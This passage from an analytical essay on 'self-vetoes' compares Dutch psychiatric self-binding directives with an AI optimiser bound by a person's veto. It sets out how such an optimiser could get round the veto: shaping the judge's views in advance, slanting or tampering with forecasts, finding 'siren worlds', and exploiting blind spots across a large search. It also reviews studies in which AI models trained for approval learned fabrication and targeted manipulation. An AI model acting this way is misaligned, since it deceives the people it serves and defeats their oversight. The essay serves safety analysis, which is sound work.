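The patient can change or withdraw the directive, but only by going through the same steps, including the independent statement about their ability to judge. They can therefore revoke it while well but can't simply cancel it during a manic episode. This largely answers the main worry about revocation, which is how to stop a mere objection from making the directive useless without binding the patient for life to one decision.

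The safeguards respond to warnings about abuse that judges, psychiatrists and patients' organisations gave before the first law. The explanatory memorandum to that law, also from Officiële Bekendmakingen, mentions these warnings and concludes that the patient's free will must be the guide and that the wording must be precise. Clinicians and relatives may have their own reasons for wanting a difficult patient in hospital, and a vague directive would make that easier to arrange.

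### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest body of evidence on what patients think comes from Britain, where such directives have no equivalent legal force. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed an online survey in which the charity Bipolar UK asked people on its mailing list whether it was a good idea to have a "self-binding statement" that others should respect even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) said it definitely or probably was, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

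The researchers then analysed the reasons of 565 people who had explained their answers clearly enough. Of these, 463 (82%) supported the directive. This share is higher than in the whole survey partly because neutral respondents seldom gave reasons. Among the supporters, 411 (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking or their decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner or reducing the risk of suicide. Most supporters seem to value the directive more for letting the right self decide than for avoiding harm.

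Of the 65 people who rejected the idea and gave reasons, 26 made nearly the opposite claim, that their thinking when unwell is still valid. One respondent wrote that mania makes them happy and productive and helps them move forward in life, and expected that a psychiatrist would never believe it. This person was presumably well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so mania doesn't easily explain the objection. The response suggests that some people, when well, endorse what they want when unwell, and that a directive would be wrong for them even if it suited everyone else.

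People who had experienced compulsory detention were no more hostile than the rest. Of the 193 respondents who had been detained at least once and whose reasons were recorded, 165 (85%) were in favour. Their answers are some of the most useful evidence in the survey, because these people knew what they were agreeing to.

The results have serious limits. The mailing list had 20,134 addresses, and only 1,131 people completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, a response rate of 5.6%. People interested in planning their care were probably more likely to reply. Most respondents were white British, well educated and female, and nobody checked their diagnoses. The question also began with "Some people think" and the suggestion that such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

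A deeper limit is that most respondents were probably well when they answered, since the survey was an online questionnaire about planning their future care. The 77% therefore largely reflects what people think, while well, about whether their well selves should decide. Some support from after treatment comes from a small body of research, mentioned by Gergel and colleagues, in which a substantial proportion of patients who had received involuntary treatment later thought it was justified. But those patients had recovered by then, and a survey is unlikely to get a considered answer from somebody in the middle of a manic episode.

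The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for the abolition of involuntary treatment and considers it discriminatory to deny anyone legal authority because of impaired decision-making. But it also supports everyone's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues argue that self-binding directives may ease this tension, since the person who receives the compulsory treatment asked for it.

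### How directives work in practice

For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands about enforceable directives: seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and a policy expert. Most saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. Some said that a directive can prevent compulsory care, because patients may accept treatment voluntarily when reminded of what they decided when well.

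Their complaints were mainly practical. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. Authorisation should have taken three days but took longer. In another case, a patient had asked in her directive to be given medication as soon as she was admitted, but the ward did not learn of the directive for a week.

Patients and clinicians also found it hard to judge when a directive's triggers had been met. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and she found it difficult to say when that became hypomania, a milder form of mania. Another patient's sister phoned to say that things were going wrong. The clinicians replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was the matter, but the sister proved right within a few weeks.

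Bipolar disorder produces recognisable symptoms, which these patients' relatives and clinicians had seen before. If it is still hard to tell when a directive should take effect, it would probably be much harder to tell when ordinary persuasion has turned Bob into someone his earlier self would reject.

The interviews can't show how typical these experiences are, because Van Melle and colleagues recruited only people with experience of directives, who were likely to favour them. Three of the seven patients also worked in mental health institutions, and very few Dutch patients complete a directive.

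People also use weaker forms of advance planning much less than surveys of their attitudes might suggest. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* (Stephenson, Gergel et al., 2020) reviews two surveys of how people with bipolar disorder use the formal options under the Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales. About 11% in one survey and 17% in the other had made a statement requesting treatments, and about 10% and 6% had made a formal refusal. Lack of information and support may explain much of the gap, but designers of a self-veto shouldn't assume that people who like the idea would set one up carefully.

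Both patients and professionals worried that a directive might no longer match what the patient wants. Some British respondents feared that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document, and a Dutch psychologist thought that directives did not always reflect patients' current wishes. This problem differs from distorted thinking during an episode because the patient has changed their mind, as Don did, and the directive enforces a preference they no longer hold, whether well or ill.

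Under the first Dutch law, recorded in Staatsblad (2006), a directive lasted one year and the patient could renew it for a year at a time. The current law requires each directive to have an expiry date but lets the people who draw it up decide how long it lasts. An expiry date makes sense whether preferences are stable or not. If the patient still agrees, renewing the directive takes little effort, and if they have changed their mind, it lapses.

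### What carries over to a self-veto

| | Dutch self-binding directive | Standing self-veto |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Circumstances that the patient has described, such as stopping medication | The earlier self's rejection of a predicted self |
| Reason to discount the later self | A recognised illness that impairs judgement | Different values, perhaps with no impairment |
| What the earlier self knows | Usually, what previous episodes were like | What a forecast tells them |
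| Outside checks | An independent expert at signing and a judge before treatment | None, unless designers add them |
| Duration | A fixed period, with a limit on treatment | Possibly a lifetime |
| Revocation | Possible while the patient can judge their interests | Depends on the design |

Designers could copy several of these features. A person could name particular changes they want to prevent, set the veto to expire after a year, and have someone independent check that they understood what they were signing. Each would make the veto narrower, and naming particular changes would help most with interpretation. If Original Bob refused to let an AI show him conspiracy theories, his refusal would be much clearer than one covering every self he might one day dislike.

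The reason for overruling the later self is harder to apply to Bob. In psychiatry, the earlier self prevails because the later one temporarily can't judge properly, and after recovery the patient can say whether the directive was right. If converted Bob can judge his interests, the same rules would let him revoke original Bob's veto. And if his conversion is permanent, there will be no recovered Bob to say whether overruling him was right.

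The medical evidence therefore gives little support for letting an earlier self keep a veto over a later self who is capable and merely disagrees. It doesn't weaken original Bob's right to refuse the change beforehand, because the rules for dementia and bipolar disorder concern people who have already changed.

But even someone who refuses before the change needs to know what they are refusing. A patient with bipolar disorder can draw on their own past episodes and compare the psychiatrist's predictions with a sister's memory of the last one. Original Bob has never been converted, so neither he nor anyone who knows him can remember an earlier conversion. His information about the later Bob may come entirely from the optimiser, which may also be the party proposing the change. An independent expert could confirm that he was calm, competent and free from pressure when he answered, and still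 have no way of knowing whether the forecast was true.

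## Whether an optimiser can get round the veto

Suppose Bob has a veto, and the optimiser's objective gives his conversion to conspiracy theories a high score. The optimiser can get round the veto if it finds a course of action that converts him and that he doesn't refuse. This requires no hostility towards Bob, because a search for the highest-scoring course that passes the veto will favour any mistake that lets a higher-scoring course through.

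### Where the test can go wrong

Original Bob refuses the conspiracy theories because he rates them below inaction. An optimiser can get a different answer in several ways without giving him anything he would want.

The optimiser could get round the veto by influencing Bob before he judges. If months of mildly conspiratorial jokes had raised his rating of a showing from −100 to 10, he would rate it the same as inaction, and the veto would allow it. The jokes themselves would also go untested unless the veto had covered everything since the optimiser's first contact with him.

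A living judge also sees only a description of the future, and any description of several years of someone's life leaves out nearly everything. If the optimiser chooses what to include by its effect on the verdict, it can win approval without lying. For example, if converted Bob had new friends and a sense of purpose, the description could dwell on those.

The forecast behind the description may be wrong. Accidental errors go in both directions, but a search discards futures that the forecast makes look worse than they are and keeps those whose harms the forecast missed. Tampering is also a danger if the optimiser writes the forecast or controls the instruments people use to check it.

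If a model of Bob gives the verdict, that verdict may differ from Bob's own in unfamiliar cases. A model trained on his reactions to ordinary news could predict those reactions very well but be unreliable about a future in which he shares his memories with a thousand other people. A powerful search is likely to reach such futures, because they may score far higher than familiar ones.

Finally, inaction, the default after a refusal, may get worse. Bob rates it at 10 a step. If he rated it at −100, the conspiracy theories would pass the veto, since he rates them at −100 too. The veto compares both courses from the same starting point, so the optimiser can't lower the baseline when the veto is applied. But it may have done so earlier, for instance by letting Bob lose his other sources of news and company.

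### Futures that look good to the judge

In one thought experiment, a superintelligent AI is secretly malicious. People allow it only to propose future worlds, along with honest plans for reaching them, and they carry out the plan for whichever world they approve. The AI can do harm only through what it chooses to propose, so it would look for a "siren world", a future that its inspectors find irresistible but that hides enormous suffering.

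The attraction could be subtle. The world might look strange at first, but seem worth understanding. The longer people studied it, the more they would seem to learn about their own values, and they would come to see each doubt as further confirmation. The inspection that was supposed to protect them would instead persuade them to accept it. Meanwhile, the suffering could be somewhere they never thought to look, because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks.

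If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through possible futures will eventually find one, even without a malicious AI and whatever the motives of the people running the search. The search may also find "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector.

A good future would probably score lower on appearance than a marketing world, one built to look good. Suppose one optimiser looks after free people who are happy, and another runs puppets that it can make appear to feel anything. If an outside observer scores both populations on how happy they look, the puppets will score higher, because free people have bad days and don't spend their time announcing how happy they are.

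A self-veto is safer than this kind of contest, because a future can pass without Bob preferring it to every other. The search selects only weakly for futures he misjudges, unless U, the designers' objective, tends to favour the kinds of future he would refuse. If it does, the search will end up at one he mistakenly accepts.

### What a larger search does to a small error

Suppose Bob fails to veto one in every 1,000 bad futures, and any bad future he lets through outscores every good one. If his errors are independent, a search that includes N bad candidates has a 1 − 0.999^N chance of ending in a bad future.

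| Bad candidates searched | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A judge who catches 99.9% of bad futures would be excellent protection in ordinary life, where people might put a few dozen serious proposals to him. He would be almost no protection against a search over 10,000 bad candidates, because he would miss about ten of them. To reduce the risk of missing any to 1%, he would need an error rate of about one in a million.

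The argument that an optimiser can get round the veto depends heavily on the assumption that bad futures outscore good ones. Suppose the search also includes 10,000 good futures, of which Bob accepts 70%. About 7,000 good futures and ten bad ones then pass. If U were unrelated to how good a future is, the highest-scoring survivor would be bad only about 0.14% of the time, the same as if the optimiser had picked a survivor at random. The danger comes from combining a larger search with a U that rewards what the veto is supposed to prevent, as moment-by-moment scoring does when it rewards Bob's conversion.

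The risk also depends on whether Bob's errors are independent. Suppose the 10,000 bad futures fall into 100 groups of 100, and each group relies on one blind spot, so that Bob passes either all of a group or none of it. The search then has only 100 independent chances, and the risk falls to 9.5%, but any failure lets through at least 100 bad futures. If all the bad futures rely on the same blind spot, the risk stays at 0.1% however large the search is, but a Bob who has that blind spot refuses none of them.

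Correlation is more worrying across many people. If a company modelled a million users in the same way, one blind spot could defeat all their vetoes at once. Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. Two judges who each miss one bad future in 1,000, independently, would both miss only one in a million, so the risk that any of 10,000 bad candidates gets past both falls to about 1%. A second judge with the same blind spots as the first would not reduce the risk.

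These figures assume a search that learns nothing from Bob's refusals. One that adapted to them would need fewer attempts.

### Evidence on influenced judges

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* tested what happens when people meet a simulated future self before making a decision. Its 192 participants were aged 18 to 28, lived in the United States and were each facing a decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or take a job. A control group of 37 thought about the decision in their usual way. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to talk to one, two or three avatars, usually for 7 to 10 minutes in total. Each avatar had the participant's face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of their voice, and described the life that had followed from one of the options.

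| Avatars shown | Change measured | With avatars | Control | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Moved either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option, C | Moved to the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the avatars had no effect. Neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, although the effect of a single avatar is described as significant in the abstract. The result for option A looks weaker still, because it rests on 7 of 38 people against 3 of 37, and a one-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.17. (For option B, the control figure is given elsewhere in the paper as 2.7%, which fits the paper's other totals better.) One-sided presentation may well steer people, but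 these groups are too small to show by how much.

More people changed their minds after seeing both options than after meeting a single avatar, and they moved in both directions, so a balanced presentation can still influence a judge. In the group that met three avatars, 8 of 40 chose an option that the system had invented from their stated goals. The paper treats this as a welcome expansion of choice, and it may have been. The result also suggests that whoever adds options can influence the outcome without arguing against the existing ones. The study measured what people said they would choose, not what they later did.

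Much larger experiments show how well AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated conversation did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

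The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner had made false claims. Someone in Bob's position could feel well informed after an hour with an AI and have little idea how much of what it told him was true.

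Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes to people's views, but less so about the veto, because an optimiser may not need Bob's agreement to last. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and opinions on policy are probably easier to move than someone's sense of who they want to be.

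### What systems learn when agreement is the goal

The AI systems in those experiments had instructions to persuade. Other researchers have trained models only to win a listener's approval or agreement, without telling them how. These models are closer to an optimiser facing a veto.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to use a fixed list of evidence to convince a juror, played by another model. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting. With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training increased the average change from 49 percentage points to 86 for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for a larger one. Fabricated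 claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

After training, the smaller prosecutor made at least one fabricated claim in 73% of trials before a neutral juror and in nearly all trials before a sceptical one. A strict veto could similarly put more pressure on an optimiser to find ways past it. Dishonesty and logical argument were both associated with larger changes of mind, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

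Earlier work found that models can learn which people to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting, some of these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage these habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice, so its behaviour would have looked fine on average.

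Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which is roughly a veto over what the chatbot could learn. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

All these listeners were models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, provides evidence from real users. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a chatbot's reply. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rates at which users gave them. They then trained a chatbot partly to score well on these predictions. The version trained with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more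 of them from live users, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

The predictor correctly forecast that people would respond with hearts, but a heart is only a rough sign of a useful reply, and the chatbot learned easy ways to get one. A model of Bob could predict what he would accept just as accurately, and an optimiser could still find easy ways to get his acceptance. Bob's case is also harder because Meta's predictor drew on a million examples from many users, while a self-veto needs a model of one man.

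Other studies of the same kind also found that dishonesty increased. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared small language models before and after training for user satisfaction. When the truth was unknown, the models made positive claims 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the truth was negative, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that training models to win sales, votes or attention brought small gains in performance and sharp increases in deception.

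### Freezing the judge

Designers could record a model of Bob before the optimiser has any contact with him and use that model for every verdict. Nothing the optimiser later did to Bob himself could then change the model.

However, the optimiser could test any number of futures against a frozen model, and the model would make the same mistake each time. The living Bob might notice that every proposal he sees mentions friendship and start to wonder why. Freezing the model also preserves whatever influences had already reached Bob.

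The veto may also fail if the future is very strange. The frozen model might be able to interpret so little of it that it could assess only whether later Bob seemed happy. Its verdict would then depend on the later self's approval, which the optimiser can produce. The same thing happens if the model's information about the future comes mainly from what people living in it have written, since converted Bob will write a favourable report. Plainer facts, such as what Bob eats and whom he sees, are harder to slant but also harder to interpret.

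A waiting period offers some of the same protection without a model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a conversation had faded after several months, so designers could ask Bob twice, half a year apart, and act only if he accepted both times. This would help against one persuasive conversation but do little against an AI that he talks to every day.

### A second forecast and a balanced account

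A second forecaster with no stake in the proposal could predict its results separately. If the two forecasters' errors were independent, this would help as much as the second judge in the arithmetic above. But two AI systems trained on much the same material would probably make many of the same errors, and the second would need to be nearly as capable as the optimiser to follow its plans. Treating any disagreement between the forecasts as a refusal is the safest rule, but it would let the second forecaster block a change that Bob wanted.

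Christiano and colleagues consider a similar defence against tampering, in which many cameras and sensors monitor each other. They think using several sensors is sensible but don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. They also dislike the idea of people continually adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI.

Even a correct forecast can be presented to Bob in a misleading way, so he might want a balanced account. The avatar study supports showing more than one future, but its avatars all described good outcomes, and Bob would need to hear what was bad about each option too. He would also need advocates of similar ability, and a human arguing against an AI's proposal would normally be at a disadvantage. Limiting the AI to human length and speed might even the contest, but it would reduce the AI's influence without removing it. The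 limited AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study still moved people about as far as the best human debaters did.

### Searching less

Another defence weakens the search and leaves the judge unchanged. The optimiser could examine futures in random order and take the first one that Bob accepts. With equal numbers of good and bad futures, and the acceptance rates used earlier, the chance of ending up with a bad one is about 0.14%, however many futures there are. The drawback is that the optimiser stops at the first acceptable future and may miss a much better one.

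The optimiser could instead choose the best of a limited number of futures. Suppose one future in 10^100 is good, one in 10^120 is a siren world, and the rest are mediocre. A search of 10^101 futures would find about ten good ones on average, with about one chance in 10^19 of including a siren world. But a search of this size would be safe only because these invented figures make good futures far more common than siren worlds, and nobody knows the real proportions.

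People could also restrict the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about which policies or technologies to pursue give 2^25 combinations, or about 33.6 million futures. This set is so small compared with all possible futures that it might contain no siren world. But if half of the combinations were bad, a judge who wrongly approves one in 1,000 bad futures would still let about 17,000 through. The restriction also fails if one of the 25 decisions is whether to switch on another AI that searches for whatever people will approve.

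Limits on search may be hard to maintain, because a developer who searched harder would usually get better results by its own measure.

### Asking the system what it knows

A misleading forecast is most troubling when the system that made it has the information to correct it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the tampered camera still shows it in place. The AI could hardly predict that footage without representing the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

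The natural approach is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. But this training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the model has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both answer every training question correctly. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people, and people can't supply the correct answers in those cases. Christiano and colleagues presented this in 2021 as an open problem.

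Narrow elicitation is limited to plain questions, such as whether the news Bob reads will be accurate. A solution would let him rely on the answers. Narrow elicitation targets sensor tampering and similar deception about what is happening, but not subtle persuasion, because all the answers could be true and reassuring while someone gradually talked Bob into different values.

The only protection against persuasion is then to show the judge the outcome beforehand. This works if the judge can tell from plain facts that something has gone wrong, as he could if Bob had devoted his life to making paperclips. It works less well if later Bob belongs to a movement that doesn't exist yet and holds views that present Bob can't assess.

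Wei and colleagues also found that their prosecutor models got worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, and were worse still when questioned mid-trial. Some of the false claims were therefore mistakes rather than lies, so an honest report of what such a system believes would repeat them.

### Telling a conversation from a campaign

If none of this reliably stops persuasion, Bob might have his own AI screen the messages that reach him. Suppose somebody instructs an AI assistant to talk to Bob in their name, for years if necessary, to maximise the chance that he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message would look like ordinary conversation about what is right. Bob's AI would have to distinguish this campaign from a friendship with someone who sincerely holds the ideology.

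The hopeful reply is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If the attacker's AI drafts several plausible messages and sends the one most likely to move Bob, an equally capable AI on his side can predict that effect too. It can't see the drafts the attacker discarded, but it can look for a pattern in the messages that were sent.

Suppose ordinary messages move Bob's opinion by random amounts with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Always sending the most persuasive of five drafts would move him by an average of about 1.16 points per message. Roughly one ordinary message in eight has at least that much effect, so no single message would stand out. But seven such messages would move him about 8.1 points, roughly three times the typical drift of 2.6 points from seven ordinary messages.

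This calculation assumes that honest conversation doesn't move Bob in any consistent direction. If there are good arguments for the ideology, honest conversation will also move him steadily towards it, and the filter will register the same 8.1 points. Bob's AI can explain a factual error in a message, but it can't explain the flaw in an argument about ethics that neither of them can fault. Identifying the manipulation would require knowing which ways of reasoning about values are reliable, and nobody has settled that.

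A filter could instead compare each message with what the sender would naturally say. But if Bob's sister reached an unexpected moral view through her own reflection, the filter might wrongly flag her as manipulated, and her own AI might warn her that telling Bob could get her blocked. Which moral ideas spread would then depend partly on the filters' predictions. If those predictions were wrong, people would struggle to correct them together, because anyone who suggested a change could look like an attacker. A defence meant to protect Bob's values from capture could therefore cause lock-in itself.
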